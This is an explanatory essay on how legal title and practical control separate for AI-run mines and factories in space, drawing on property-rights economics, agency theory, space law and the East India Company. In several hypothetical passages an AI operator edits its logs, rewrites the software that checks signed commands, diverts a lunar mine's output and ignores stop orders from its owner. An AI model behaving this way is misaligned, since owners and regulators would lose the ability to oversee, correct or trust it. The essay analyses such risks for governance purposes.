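# Legal title and operational control over AI-run industry in space

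## What ownership, control and distance mean for a factory in space

Space industry means mining, manufacturing and power generation away from Earth. Most of it is still only planned. In the usual plan, the owners stay on Earth and AI systems run the machines, because keeping people alive in space is expensive and radio signals take too long for anyone to steer distant equipment by hand. A company could therefore have undisputed ownership of a factory that none of its staff has seen and none could reach for years. Legal title is ownership that a court or state recognises. Operational control is the practical ability to decide what a machine or site does from moment to moment. On Earth, title and control are usually so closely linked that people seldom need to distinguish them. Across several hundred million kilometres, a company could hold title without having control, and it isn't obvious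 what the title would then be worth.

Some of these plans already appear in documents for investors. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus from the American rocket company, lists a Moon base among the company's long-term goals. Another SpaceX offering document describes lunar factories that would build AI satellites and lists asteroid mining as an opportunity. However, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), SpaceX warned investors in an earlier filing that its plans for data centres in space and settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technology and may never make money.

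Suppose one of these ventures does become profitable. An investor in Toronto holds a thousand shares in a company with a factory on an asteroid, which mines metal ore, smelts it and makes beams for sale in orbit. Her shares give her a vote and a claim on any dividends, but the company holds title to the factory and is therefore its owner. She and the other shareholders elect the company's directors. The directors appoint executives, who license an AI system from the developer that trained it and sends it updates. The AI system is the operator because it decides where to drill, when to shut the furnace down and what to do about a cracked bearing.

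Each link in this chain of control depends on something different. Shareholders have votes over directors, and the company has contracts with its executives and with the developer. A court can enforce those voting rights and contracts, but it has nothing to enforce between the developer and the software on the asteroid. The developer's control depends on the software behaving as its makers intended and on their signals still reaching it.

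Control can thin out well before the chain leaves the ground. SpaceX offered the public Class A shares with one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten votes and the right to elect a majority of the board. Elon Musk, the founder, chief executive and chairman, would control that choice through his Class B shares. A public shareholder there has good title to her shares and next to no say. (SpaceX also merged with the AI company xAI in February 2026, so in its case developer and owner are the same firm and the chain is one link shorter.)

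### Title, possession and ability

Possession is different from both title and operational control. A person possesses a thing when she physically holds it, or holds the place where it lies, and can keep other people away. A tenant possesses a flat to which the landlord has title. A lorry driver has operational control of the lorry on the motorway, but most lawyers would say that the haulage firm keeps both possession and title. Courts today treat an AI system as equipment, not as a person, so a lawyer would probably say that the company possesses its asteroid factory through its own machines, even though nobody from the company physically holds it.

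The economist Yoram Barzel's distinction between economic and legal property rights suits this situation. In *The property rights model*, Barzel (2012) defines economic rights as the ability to enjoy a piece of property and legal rights as what the state assigns to a person. Foss (2007), in *Barzel on Property Rights*, stresses the word "ability", since the economic right consists in what people believe they can do with a thing, whatever the law entitles them to do.

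Barzel and Allen (2023), in *Economic Property Rights*, use everyday examples to distinguish economic rights from legal ones. A thief who can use a stolen good has an economic right to it but no legal one. Squatters hold their land less securely than legal owners do because they can expect less help from the police and the courts. Employees who use the office copier for their Christmas letters are part-owners of it in the economic sense, because stopping them would cost the firm more than the paper they use. Barzel and Allen argue that legal rights usually strengthen economic ones, but that a person can have either without the other.

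An economic right also comes in degrees. Barzel and Allen measure its strength as the probability that a person's choice about a thing will be carried out. They lay out a person's ownership as a grid, with a row for each attribute of the thing and a column for each kind of choice. For the asteroid company, the chance that it can sell its title to a buyer in London might be close to 1, while the chance that it can decide which alloy the furnace pours tonight is close to 0. The chance that next year's beams will arrive in Earth orbit as ordered is somewhere in between, and a sensible buyer would ask about it. So ownership of a distant factory can weaken gradually, cell by cell, while the entry in the register stays the same.

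This usage has critics. Cole and Grossman, in *The Meaning of Property Rights*, complain that economists define property rights inconsistently and in ways that lawyers and judges would not recognise, and that policy based on such definitions could turn out badly. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson objected that Barzel's scheme devalues property rights. Barzel (2015), in *What are ‘property rights’, and why do they matter?*, replied that both of his notions describe behaviour without evaluating it. The critics seem right that calling a thief an owner invites confusion, which can be avoided by using "title" for what courts recognise and "control" for what someone can do. Barzel's underlying point still holds under these terms, because much of title's practical value comes from the police and bailiffs who help enforce it, and there are none on an asteroid.

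### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

Owners can lose control through theft, but they more commonly lose it by approving whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Their example is close to the Toronto investor's. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

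Their model has a superior and a subordinate choosing among projects. With probability E the superior learns what each project is worth, and then picks her own favourite, with profit B. With probability 1 − E she learns nothing. If the subordinate has found out (probability e), he proposes *his* favourite, and she accepts it, because a blind choice of her own might be much worse. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests agree. Her expected profit, before the cost of supervising, is

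E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

Put in some illustrative numbers: B = 100, α = 0.6, e = 0.9. A superior who is informed half the time expects 50 + 27 = 77, and her subordinate effectively decides in 45% of cases. If distance and overwork push E down to 0.05, she expects 5 + 51.3, or about 56, and he decides in about 86% of cases. Her formal authority is exactly what it was. (The drop is somewhat overstated. In the full model a subordinate whom nobody interferes with works harder at finding good projects, so e goes up as E goes down. Whether an AI system would respond like that is another matter.)

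Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority from superiors to subordinates. When a decision will soon lose its value, the superior checks it briefly or not at all. Many decisions at an asteroid factory will be this urgent, because they will lose their value before a question can reach Earth.

In the model, the superior "can always reverse her subordinate's decision", but lacks the knowledge to do it well. The paper relaxes this assumption in a variant where the subordinate acts first and the superior can stop him afterwards, but only at a cost. She then intervenes only when the stakes exceed the cost. A distant factory looks like an extreme version of this variant. If the factory is worth 60 and retaking it would cost 70, nobody will try to retake it, and the operator may be able to work that out too.

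### Knowing, commanding and compelling

Enforcement therefore depends on whether the owner can know what the operator does, command it to do something else, and compel it if it doesn't comply.

It is hard for the owner to know what happens at the site, because reports from it pass through instruments and transmitters that the operator runs. A production log showing 900 tonnes is evidence of that output only if the operator has not edited the log, or if an independent source, such as a second satellite or the weight of arriving cargo, gives the same figure.

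Commanding the factory requires a working radio link and a machine designed to carry out the orders it receives. Engineers can make the factory accept only orders that carry the owner's cryptographic signature, which blocks commands from outsiders. This does not by itself stop an operator that can rewrite the software that checks the signature.

Compelling the operator of a factory in space means either going there with enough force or withholding something the operator needs. On the use of force, *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*, an essay in the online magazine The Space Review, says, "That which cannot reach cannot rule directly." It predicts that embargoes in space will work more through expired access keys than through patrols, and that whoever manages docking, fuel and relays will hold practical authority. That seems plausible near Earth, where everyone will need those services,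 but less so for a site that makes its own fuel and seldom docks with anything.

An owner can lose one of these abilities without losing the others. An owner who sees everything but can compel nothing can watch a theft but not stop it. If the owner has a warship but no information, it may punish an honest operator for a broken antenna.

### Fast messages, slow ships

Light-lag is the time a signal travelling at the speed of light takes to cover a distance. For control, the round trip matters, because news of an event has to reach Earth and the reply has to travel back. No engineering can make the round trip shorter than 2d/c, where d is the distance and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second.

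The distances to the Moon and Mars come from the Canadian Space Agency's *Distances between Earth and the International Space Station, the Moon and Mars*. Distances to the asteroid belt can be given in astronomical units. One unit is the distance from Earth to the Sun, which light crosses in about 8.3 minutes according to *Light-Minute and Light-Year*. Most of the belt lies between 2.2 and 3.2 units from the Sun, so an asteroid there is between 1.2 and 4.2 units from Earth, depending on where both are in their orbits. As a check, a round-trip signal to the Juno probe at Jupiter, which lies beyond the belt, takes 1 hour 36 minutes according to Scripps News' *Space Is So Big, Even Speed-Of-Light Messaging Can Seem Slow*.

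| Destination | Distance from Earth | Round-trip light-lag (2d/c) | One-way trip for a spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,400 km | 2.6 seconds | about 3 days (Apollo) |
| Mars | 55.7 to 401.3 million km | 6.2 to 44.6 minutes | about 7 months (Perseverance rover) |
| Asteroid belt | roughly 180 to 630 million km | 20 to 70 minutes | nearly 4 years (Dawn probe, to Vesta) |
| Nearest star, Proxima Centauri | 4.2 light-years | 8.4 years | about 70,000 years at Voyager 1's speed |

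A person on Earth could still drive a digger on the Moon, though slowly. In the asteroid belt, the AI on site would have to deal with anything that takes less than twenty minutes to go wrong. That alone doesn't threaten ownership. NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars has a signal delay of four to 24 minutes each way and steers around rocks by itself, yet nobody doubts that NASA owns it. The rover controls its own movements from moment to moment, but it still follows the instructions it is sent for the next day, and ownership would be threatened if it stopped following them.

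At that point the last column of the table matters more than the one before it. Voyager 1, the most distant object people have made, shows the gap at its widest. It reached one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, and *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone* (Gohd, 2026) reports that a signal now takes 24 hours to get there. *NASA's Voyager 1 probe is about to reach a distance* (BBC Sky at Night Magazine, 2026) notes that the probe left more than 48 years ago. The probe therefore took over 17,500 times as long as a signal to cover that distance.

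Trip times alone understate how long an owner needs to respond, since a spacecraft can't always leave when its owner would like. Good departure dates for Mars come about every 26 months. An owner who has just missed one must wait 26 months for the next, and the trip takes another seven, so force arrives nearly three years after the decision to send it, even if a ship is ready. The full response delay runs from the operator's breach until a sanction reaches the operator. It therefore also includes the time to notice the breach and agree on what to do, which may take a board of directors a long time.

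The old chartered companies, to which European states granted trading or governing rights overseas, sent letters and soldiers on the same ships. A director in London might learn of a fraud in Asia half a year after it happened, and his reprimand or a new governor would take another half year to arrive. Within the solar system, messages travel much faster than force. The owner of an asteroid factory might learn of a diversion within the hour but need years to get a force there.

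The early warning is still useful because in those years the owner can stop payments, warn customers, refuse cargo and cancel keys by radio. The distant trader's employer could do none of that quickly. Whether these measures work depends on how much the factory still needs from Earth. Over interstellar distances the owner loses even this advantage, because news takes more than four years to arrive and force would take thousands of times longer with any engine yet flown.

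### What an owner pays for acting through someone else

An operator can cost a factory's owner money in more ordinary ways than by taking the factory. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the standard account. In an agency relationship, a principal engages an agent to act on its behalf and hands over some of the decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Agency cost is the sum of three items.

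- Monitoring is what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent. It includes budget limits and operating rules as well as inspection. For the asteroid company it might be a second satellite with its own cameras and its own radio.
- Bonding is what the *agent's* side spends to guarantee good conduct, or to ensure compensation for bad. A human manager may post a bond. For an AI operator the developer would probably have to do it, say by paying for an outside audit of the software or putting money in escrow.
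- The residual loss is what the principal still loses after all that, because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would have served her best.

Suppose the factory would earn 100 a year under a perfectly faithful operator. The company spends 8 on the satellite, the developer spends 3 on audits, and the operator uses ore worth 6 for equipment that it prefers and nobody ordered. Together these make an agency cost of 17. If the next-best use of the money earns less than the remaining 83, the company accepts this cost.

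Eliminating the residual loss is seldom worth the cost. Spending 8 on another satellite to reduce the loss by 4 would be a waste. Monitoring from a distance costs more and catches less, so a sensible owner far away will accept a larger loss than one nearby. Jensen and Meckling add that such costs arise at every level of an organisation. The Toronto investor bears them for the directors, the executives and the developer as well as for the machine.

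This assumes that the agency relationship continues. A company that loses 17 out of 100 still owns a factory in every useful sense. Losing the factory itself requires a separate calculation. Agency theory may also fit an AI system only loosely, because Jensen and Meckling wrote about people with contracts.

### When a distant operator stays loyal

That calculation can be simple. Suppose the operator could divert the whole asset to its own ends and would gain G by doing so. With probability p the owner detects the diversion and acts on it. The sanction takes from the operator something worth V to it, but only after the response delay of T years. A loss later weighs less than a loss now, and d, the yearly discount factor, says how much less: with d = 0.95, losing 100 in a year's time counts as losing 95 today. (From here on d is the discount factor and no longer a distance.) Diverting the asset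 therefore brings G at once and an expected loss of p × d^T × V. The operator stays loyal if

G ≤ p × d^T × V.

This collects the factors in one place but is not a theorem. Monitoring affects p, distance affects T, and V is the owner's remaining hold.

Take G = 50, V = 100, p = 0.8 and d = 0.95. With a response delay of one year, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76, which exceeds 50, so the operator has no reason to defect. With a delay of ten years, 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.6, and the right-hand side falls to about 48. This is just below 50, so the operator now has a reason to defect. The break-even delay is a little over nine years.

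A ship would take about three years to reach Mars if it missed a departure date, and perhaps five to reach the asteroid belt, including a year of preparation. Both are well under nine years, so at these values the threat of sending a ship would suffice in both places. The delay would reach ten years only if people on Earth were also slow, taking three years to notice, two to argue, and five to prepare and fly.

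The result is sensitive to the other numbers, as a few variations with G = 50 and V = 100 make plain:

| Chance of detection, p | Discount factor, d | Delay in years, T | Right-hand side | Loyal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 1 | 76 | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 10 | 48 | no |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | 54 | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 10 | 72 | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 3 | 41 | no |

Better monitoring can make up for a long delay, as the third row shows, and it is probably cheaper than faster ships. Delay enters the formula only through the discount factor, d, which reflects how patient the operator is. An operator that cares as much about the year 2100 as about tomorrow has d = 1, and a punishment ten years away deters it as well as one next week. A very impatient operator cannot be deterred by a punishment three years away. Economists can at least estimate d for people, but nobody knows what value, if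 any, would describe an AI system that runs a smelter.

The kind of sanction also matters, because T is much smaller for a sanction sent as a signal than for one sent by ship. News of a breach at Proxima Centauri takes 4.2 years to reach Earth, and a signal cancelling a key takes another 4.2 years to go back, so T is 8.4 years. With the original values, the right-hand side is then 52, which is just enough. If Earth sends a ship instead, at a tenth of the speed of light, which no engine can yet reach, T rises to about 46 years and the right-hand side drops to 7 or 8.

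The formula favors the owner in two ways. It holds G fixed, although a factory that copies itself could be worth much more by the time anyone arrives. It also includes the owner's willingness to act in p, and an owner who threatens to spend 70 to recover 60 may be bluffing.

A more serious assumption concerns V. The condition presumes that the operator values something the owner can withhold, meaning only that the prospect of losing it would change the operator's choices. A company's man overseas could lose his wages, his good name, his family at home and the chance of ever going back to them. An AI operator might depend on spare parts or replacement chips from Earth, or its training might have left it caring whether the company keeps it running. It might also neither need nor care about anything the company could withhold. Then V is zero, and so is the right-hand side, at every distance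 and with any amount of monitoring. The smallest gain from diversion would be enough to tempt the operator, and the owner would be relying entirely on its builders having made one that had nothing to gain from diversion.

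## What title to a lunar mine amounts to under present law

If an operator on Earth took its employer's property, the employer would go to court. If the operator of a mine on the Moon did the same, the outcome would depend on what the court recognised as the employer's property and whom its orders could reach. Suppose a company in Denver wants to dig ice near the lunar south pole and sell it as water and rocket fuel. It sends six diggers, a heater and a tank, and licenses an AI system from a developer in London to run them. Others might be working on the Moon at the same time. According to *President Donald J. Trump Launches a New Age of American Space Achievement* (2025), a White House summary of an executive order, the United States aims to return people to the Moon by 2028 and to have the first parts of a permanent outpost there by 2030.

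Its rights start with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, to which all the major space powers belong.

### The ground, the licence and the machines

Under Article II of the treaty, no state can acquire any part of the Moon by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". The ban is on *national* appropriation, but a company would have a weak argument that it is exempt, because a state that recorded the Denver company as owner of a crater would be granting land it has no right to grant.

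American officials have sometimes spoken as if this rule did not exist. In August 2025 Sean Duffy, then acting head of NASA, said that the United States wanted to reach the best part of the Moon first "and claim that for America" (Nelson and Schuman, 2026, *Return to the Moon*). On 6 September 2026, according to Open Magazine's *From ‘The Moon is ours’ to ‘Hormuz is American territory’* (2026), President Donald Trump posted a picture of the Moon with an American flag and the words "THE MOON IS OURS", without explanation. The fact-checking site Snopes wrote only that he had "implied" American ownership. *Fact Check* (Malashenko, 2026) established that a longer post about rare Moon metals, which spread two days later, was satire. A picture with a slogan is not a formal claim. A formal claim would breach Article II unless the United States first left the treaty, which takes a year's notice,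 and even then other states could reply that the rule had become customary law.

Using robots can break the rule as easily as sending settlers can. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a working group's study that does not formally represent the institute's views, gives the example of an AI system that sets up a perimeter on its own, controls access and keeps others out. This is awkward for mine operators, who need to keep other people away from their diggers and stockpiles.

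Article VI makes each state directly responsible for what its companies do in space, and requires "the appropriate" state to authorise and continually supervise them. The International Institute of Space Law explains that this responsibility is unusual because international law does not normally count private conduct as the state's own. Governments authorise and supervise companies mainly by issuing licences. The Denver company would need at least a launch licence and permission to use radio frequencies.

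The treaty does not define the appropriate state. Most legal writers include at least the state with jurisdiction over the object, but AI makes the choice harder. The institute's working group imagined an AI-run satellite with its operating state, software developer, cloud server and data centre in four different countries, and its members could not agree. One member thought that the developer's state could be responsible, because probably only that state can supervise the software's maintenance and updates. Others preferred the state that deploys and operates the machine. Under the first view, the British government would supervise the mine, and under the second, the American government would. The second seems better because the supervisor ought to have power over the company that profits, though the first has some merit because an American inspector in Denver can't change the code.

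The company's best protection is Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty. A company that owns a digger on Earth still owns it in flight, on the Moon and after its return. The rule also covers objects "landed or constructed on a celestial body" and their component parts. The state that registered the digger keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it.

"Control" in Article VIII means a legal power. A dead satellite that has not responded to a command for twenty years is still under the jurisdiction and control of the state that registered it. A heater that carried out no commands from Denver would have the same status, so control under the treaty can continue long after operational control ends.

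### Who owns the ice

Article II does not mention extraction, so it is unclear who owns a tonne of ice once a machine has dug it up. Taking the ice may be appropriation "by any other means", or the ice may be like fish from the high seas, which belong to whoever catches them although nobody owns the sea. States and experts remain sharply divided over whether space mining is lawful at all, according to *Space Mining in Practice*, an essay from the European Society of International Law.

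The United States adopted the fishing view in 2015. Under section 51303 of title 51 of the US Code, an American citizen or company that recovers a space resource commercially may possess, own, transport, use and sell it. The company gains title only when it has obtained the ice, so a deposit it has mapped but not dug belongs to nobody. The right must also accord with applicable law, "including the international obligations of the United States". Congress therefore gave the company only what the treaty permits, so the act does not settle the argument about Article II. *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* finds the act noteworthy less for its substance than as a symptom of a change in who makes space law and how.

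Luxembourg followed in 2017 with a law that opens by declaring that space resources can be owned. The law requires a company to get the government's written authorisation before looking for them. EJIL's *What on Earth is Happening to Space Law?* notes that both countries grant property rights in resources that someone has already collected. The United Arab Emirates, Japan and Brazil also authorise private extraction. Mak's *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements* adds Italy's space law of June 2025 to the newer legislation.

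A national statute binds that nation's courts. If the Denver company sold 100 tonnes of ice to a Japanese buyer and the two disputed the sale, a judge in Colorado or Tokyo would probably accept that the company had owned the ice, but a judge in a country that regards extraction as appropriation might not. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, warns that private companies may miss out on investment without a stable legal basis for owning resources.

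The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries first signed in 2020, have spread the American view abroad. Signatories affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The International Institute of Space Law counted 43 signatories in 2024, and more have joined since, though not China or Russia. The accords also provide for safety zones, which are areas around a site where someone else's activity could cause harmful interference. A signatory announces its zone, and the others agree to consult it before working there. The zone should fit the scale of the work, end when the work ends and respect everyone's freedom of access. For the Denver company, a zone would serve more to warn others than to keep them out.

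They do have a voice in the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, where a working group has been refining draft principles on space resources since March 2025. The wording in dispute there is almost the same. An October 2025 draft said, partly in brackets, that extraction does not inherently constitute national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists this among four proposed principles on which states had not yet reached a common understanding.

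In April 2026 the working group agreed to hold up to six further meetings and to aim for consensus by 2027, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Its chair's consolidated draft, published in September, selects, combines or removes earlier alternatives. Ünüvar (2026) thinks the draft principles may well become the foundations of international law on space resources (*Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*). But they are non-binding, and states are still negotiating them. The next full session is due in April 2027. In December 2026 the company's title to its ice therefore still depends on national statutes and a contested reading of Article II.

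### From the strongest title to the weakest

| What the company would like to own | Basis for its title | How well the title would stand up |
|---|---|---|
| Diggers, heater and tank shipped from Earth | Article VIII | Very well |
| Extracted ice | National statutes, with support from the Artemis Accords | Well in American courts, less certainly in countries that reject extraction |
| Diggers built on site from lunar soil | Title to the soil once dug, plus Article VIII for imported parts | Untested, and probably no better than title to the soil |
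| The crater floor and the ice still in it | None | Not at all, though a safety zone may discourage interference |

Article VIII is hardest to apply to the locally built diggers. Suppose one weighs 500 kilograms, of which 450 are metal smelted from lunar soil and 50 are motors and chips from Earth. The article plainly covers the motors and chips. Whether it covers the metal depends partly on grammar. The article mentions objects "constructed on a celestial body", but in a clause about "objects launched into outer space", and the metal was never launched. The drafters probably had in mind something like a station assembled on the Moon from parts sent from Earth.

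The company would then have to argue that it owned the soil once it had dug it up, and so owns the digger it made from that soil. That argument seems right, but it makes title to the digger depend on the same dispute as title to the ice.

Jurisdiction has the same gap. States register objects that they have launched, so a digger that nobody launched has no obvious state of registry. A court might avoid this by treating the digger as part of the mine that the company launched, but no court has had to decide. Article VI would still make the United States responsible for the company's activity, but Article VIII clearly covers less of a mine's equipment as the mine makes more of its own.

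### What a court could do about a theft

Suppose a rival company in Texas uses its rover to take 40 tonnes of ice from the Denver company's stockpile. The Denver company can sue in an American court, which can order the rival to pay, freeze its bank accounts and send marshals to seize its offices. The government can also suspend the rival's licences. All of this can be done on Earth. The same method applies to a foreign rival, but the Denver company would need a court in a country where the rival has assets, and it might have to persuade that court that lunar ice can be owned at all.

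Von der Dunk, in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, explains why the method usually works. Lawyers tend to assume that the person who acts, the act and its target are all in one country. Most space activity breaks this assumption, because someone on Earth pushes a button and the result happens elsewhere. States get round the problem by regulating the person at the button, who is on their territory or is one of their nationals. Article VIII also lets a state extend its jurisdiction to the registered object itself, but von der Dunk finds that this matters mainly for missions with crews. With remote-controlled machines, it is easier to deal with the people on the ground. (Lenders who want to repossess a satellite depend on those people too.)

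Suppose the AI operator takes the ice, sending 40 tonnes a month to a second site that nobody ordered, and continues after Denver tells it to stop. No police force or bailiff acts on the Moon. Even if one did, it would have no defendant to pursue, because the law treats the AI system as equipment, although some scholars propose letting such systems own property.

The Denver company can sue the developer in London, but it may have waived that right in its contract. A study by the International Institute of Space Law quotes commercial terms under which a software supplier accepts no liability for its AI's output, and a sample clause in which the customer promises not to rely solely on the AI for critical decisions. The study recommends different contracts for space, which would make developers liable for defects in design or updates and the company flying the mission liable for operational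 risks. Under such a contract the Denver company might win in full, but it would receive only money, and the ice would still go to the second site.

A court could also order the developer to send a software update that stops the diversion. This is the most useful remedy on the list. It works if the developer still has control, meaning that the system at the mine accepts the update.

The American government's powers are not much better suited to the job. It could revoke the company's licence, but that would punish the party that had already lost control. It could also withdraw the company's radio frequencies, which private companies hold through their governments under the rules of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications. But that would cut the company's link from Denver to the mine and leave the operator to work undisturbed.

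If the runaway diggers crushed another country's rover, that country could claim compensation from the United States as the launching state, and the United States could then try to recover the money from the company. The Liability Convention of 1972 bases liability for damage in space on fault, which it does not define. It would be hard to say who was at fault if Denver had ordered the diggers to stop and they had not.

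Human companies comply with the law largely because the people in them have money, licences and liberty to lose. In the loyalty condition, the courts provide a large V for executives in Denver, London and Texas, but none for the software unless its training has led it to act on what happens to those executives. This would not matter if the operator were ordinary equipment. Nobody can sue a crane, but that does not weaken the owner's title to it, because the owner can walk over and switch it off.

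### Autonomy and the law's idea of control

Lawmakers have tied the reach of law to physical control before. Von der Dunk describes the "cannon-shot rule", under which a country's territorial sea extended as far as a cannon on the shore could fire. Custom turned this into three nautical miles. Guns improved, some countries had better ones than others, and in 1982 states settled on a maximum of twelve miles regardless of weapons. When lawyers looked for a similar boundary for outer space, they could not agree on whether control meant steering an object by radio, being able to hit it, or being able to identify it and hold someone accountable.

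Present space law relies mostly on accountability. This has worked because, as von der Dunk puts it, technology has so far been a "facilitator" and "enhancer" of what people do, and not a "creator". A person decided what each machine did, and that person could be identified. He expects advanced AI to make it doubtful whether people are still the ultimate decision-makers. He leaves open whether space law would be adequate for that situation, and suggests that basic concepts such as "national activities" and "launching State" may no longer be.

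The International Institute of Space Law is more confident that victims will have someone to claim compensation from, because at least one state launched the object or paid for the launch, whatever software is aboard. That is probably right for machines shipped from Earth. But compensation is a separate question from control, since a state can pay for the damage a digger does without being able to stop it.

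The study distinguishes automatic systems, which repeat fixed actions, from automated ones, which adjust to feedback from their surroundings. Autonomous systems also act on their own interpretation of the situation, and are to some extent beyond human control. People can keep some control through the design, for example by building in a way to interrupt the system. Under what the study calls supervisory control, the machine does the work while a person watches, advises and takes over if necessary. The Mars rover teams work this way.

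The Denver company could do the same, since signals take so little time to reach the Moon. This would easily meet Article VI's requirement of "continuing supervision" as long as the person watching could actually take over. The treaty has no rule for how long a machine may go without responding to its supervisor before supervision has ended.

The study also sets out an argument that AI software is a component, like a solar panel or a camera, so writing it is not a space activity in its own right. This would keep responsibility with the company that runs the mine. The comparison is reasonable for software that steers a digger round boulders. It fits less well once the software decides what to build next, because someone may then need to overrule its decisions, and a solar panel makes none.

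Since little can be done after a breach, the licensing state has its best chance to act before launch. It could refuse a licence unless the diggers shut down whenever a month passes without fresh signed permission from Earth. Von der Dunk expects national regulators to focus on the quality of an applicant's remote control anyway, but he questions whether governments still have the expertise to judge it, now that private space companies can hire so many of the best people. An AI-run mine would be especially difficult to judge because an inspector would have to decide before launch whether the shutdown would still work after the operator had spent ten years repairing and replacing the machines that contain it.

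## The English East India Company and its servants in Asia

The directors of the English East India Company had to judge a clerk bound for Bengal before he sailed, much as an inspector would have to judge an AI-run mine before launch. Queen Elizabeth I founded the company by charter in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade from the Cape of Good Hope to the Strait of Magellan, more than half the globe (Bogart 2015, *'There can be no Partnership with the King'*). Shareholders with enough stock elected the directors, who sent out the ships and hired the merchants, clerks and soldiers that contemporaries called the company's servants. The Crown ranked above the shareholders and could cancel the charter.

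Control failed at two links in this chain. For about eighty years from 1680, the directors in London couldn't get many of their ship captains to come home on time. From 1757, the company's employees conquered and taxed a large part of India before Parliament had decided whether a trading company should govern at all.

### Low pay and private trade

*Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) gives the voyage from London to Asia as six to eight months. An employee who wrote to the directors therefore waited at least 12 to 16 months for a reply, and usually longer, because ships sailed with the seasonal winds and a letter that missed one fleet had to wait for the next. Erikson and Bearman reckon that years would pass before the company could punish a reported offence. The reports were also unreliable, since employees wrote most of them and the ships' officers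 who carried them home had ample opportunity to collude with the writers.

The company's servants went to Asia for private trade, the business they could do there for their own profit. Their salaries were low. In the early eighteenth century a junior clerk earned about £5 a year and a senior merchant about £40. The risk was high, with 15 to 20% of the company's people dying in each sailing season. Robert Cowan, the governor of Bombay, wrote in 1733 that one man in fifty lived to return home, and that only one in ten of those brought back a fortune, though he was probably exaggerating. *Merchants and States* (Mentz 2018) finds that educated men still applied in large numbers, even for junior posts. Elihu Yale, a governor of Madras, made over £100,000 and told a younger merchant that it had taken nearly thirty years of patience.

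Much of this trade was legal. The company had once carried goods between Asian ports itself, but it withdrew in stages, formally by 1680, and left that business to its employees. (Mentz dates the withdrawal to 1665.) It was illegal, however, for employees to use the company's privileges or money for their own trade. Local rulers had exempted the company's goods from certain taxes, and merchants ashore passed off their own goods as the company's to get the exemption. They also "borrowed" company cash.

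Captains used the ships to trade for themselves. They had an allowance of cargo space for private goods between Asian ports, so they could make more by staying longer. Some deliberately missed the season for sailing home and spent an extra year going from port to port. The company leased its ships and paid a fee for each late return. Erikson and Bearman think these fees probably cost up to 36% of a season's profits. The directors could not simply appoint more obedient captains, because the shipowners sold the captaincies, and buyers could resell them or leave them to their heirs. The directors did not fully reform this system until the 1780s.

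### Finding the disobedient captains

Captains did not record their private trading in the company's logs, so Erikson and Bearman inferred it from the routes of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764. They counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in Asia longer than the average for its season and also returned to a port it had already visited, which a captain hurrying home had little reason to do. They ignored simple back-and-forth trips between two ports, because the company sometimes hired its ships out for local freight. By this measure, 288 voyages (27%) involved private trade.

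A broken mast or a late cargo could produce the same pattern. Erikson and Bearman therefore checked the measure against the captains' experience, because private trade took local knowledge. The pattern appeared in 18% of voyages under captains who already knew one of the regions on their route, and in 66% of voyages under those who knew four or more. This is good evidence that the measure captures private trade. However, 26% of voyages under captains with no experience of the region also fitted the pattern, and many of those captains may simply have been slow. The measure also misses captains who traded privately and still got home on time, as well as everything the merchants did ashore.

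Captain Henry Kent's last voyage in the *Dragon* is better documented than most. He sailed for Bengal in November 1752, but from April to July he stayed in Madagascar, where he exchanged guns, ammunition and alcohol for supplies and enslaved people, although the company had no official part in the slave trade at the time. He built slave quarters on the ship, took 74 captives aboard and collected 71 more from another company vessel. Nobody knows what he did with them. Kent then sailed between Madras, Bengal and Sumatra, missed the season and kept the ship out for another year at the company's expense.

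Captains like Kent had operational control of a ship for a year or more at the company's expense, but they were borrowing it. They had good reasons to return eventually, because the cargo was bound for Europe and their families and the market for their own imports were in England.

### Why permission worked better than pay

The merchants ashore had even more freedom than the captains, since they managed the company's money and buying for years at a time. In *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, Hejeebu (2005) draws partly on letters between Calcutta and the head office in London to explain why the merchants' contracts worked. She concludes that private trade combined with the threat of dismissal kept employees honest, while salaries and the bonds they signed before leaving did little.

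A company servant on £40 a year had little to fear from dismissal if he would lose only his salary. Private trade made the post valuable, and he could keep that trade only while he kept the post, because English people needed the company's permission to live and do business in its territory. His private business also relied on the company's warehouses, protection and reputation. If the directors had stopped all private use of these resources, they would have weakened the threat of dismissal.

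Invented figures for the loyalty condition illustrate how large the difference could be. A merchant with a salary of £40 expects to spend ten more years in Bengal and could embezzle £1,000. The directors have an even chance of catching him, and his dismissal would take two years to reach him. Because he may die before then, he discounts future income by a factor of 0.85 a year.

- If he would lose only ten years' salary, V is £400. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.85² × 400, or about £145, so he takes the money.
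- If he also makes £500 a year from private trade, V is £5,400. The right-hand side rises to about £1,950, so he leaves the money alone.

The directors achieve this without faster ships or more inspectors. They also don't have to pay the £500, although they bear any losses from employees neglecting company business for their own.

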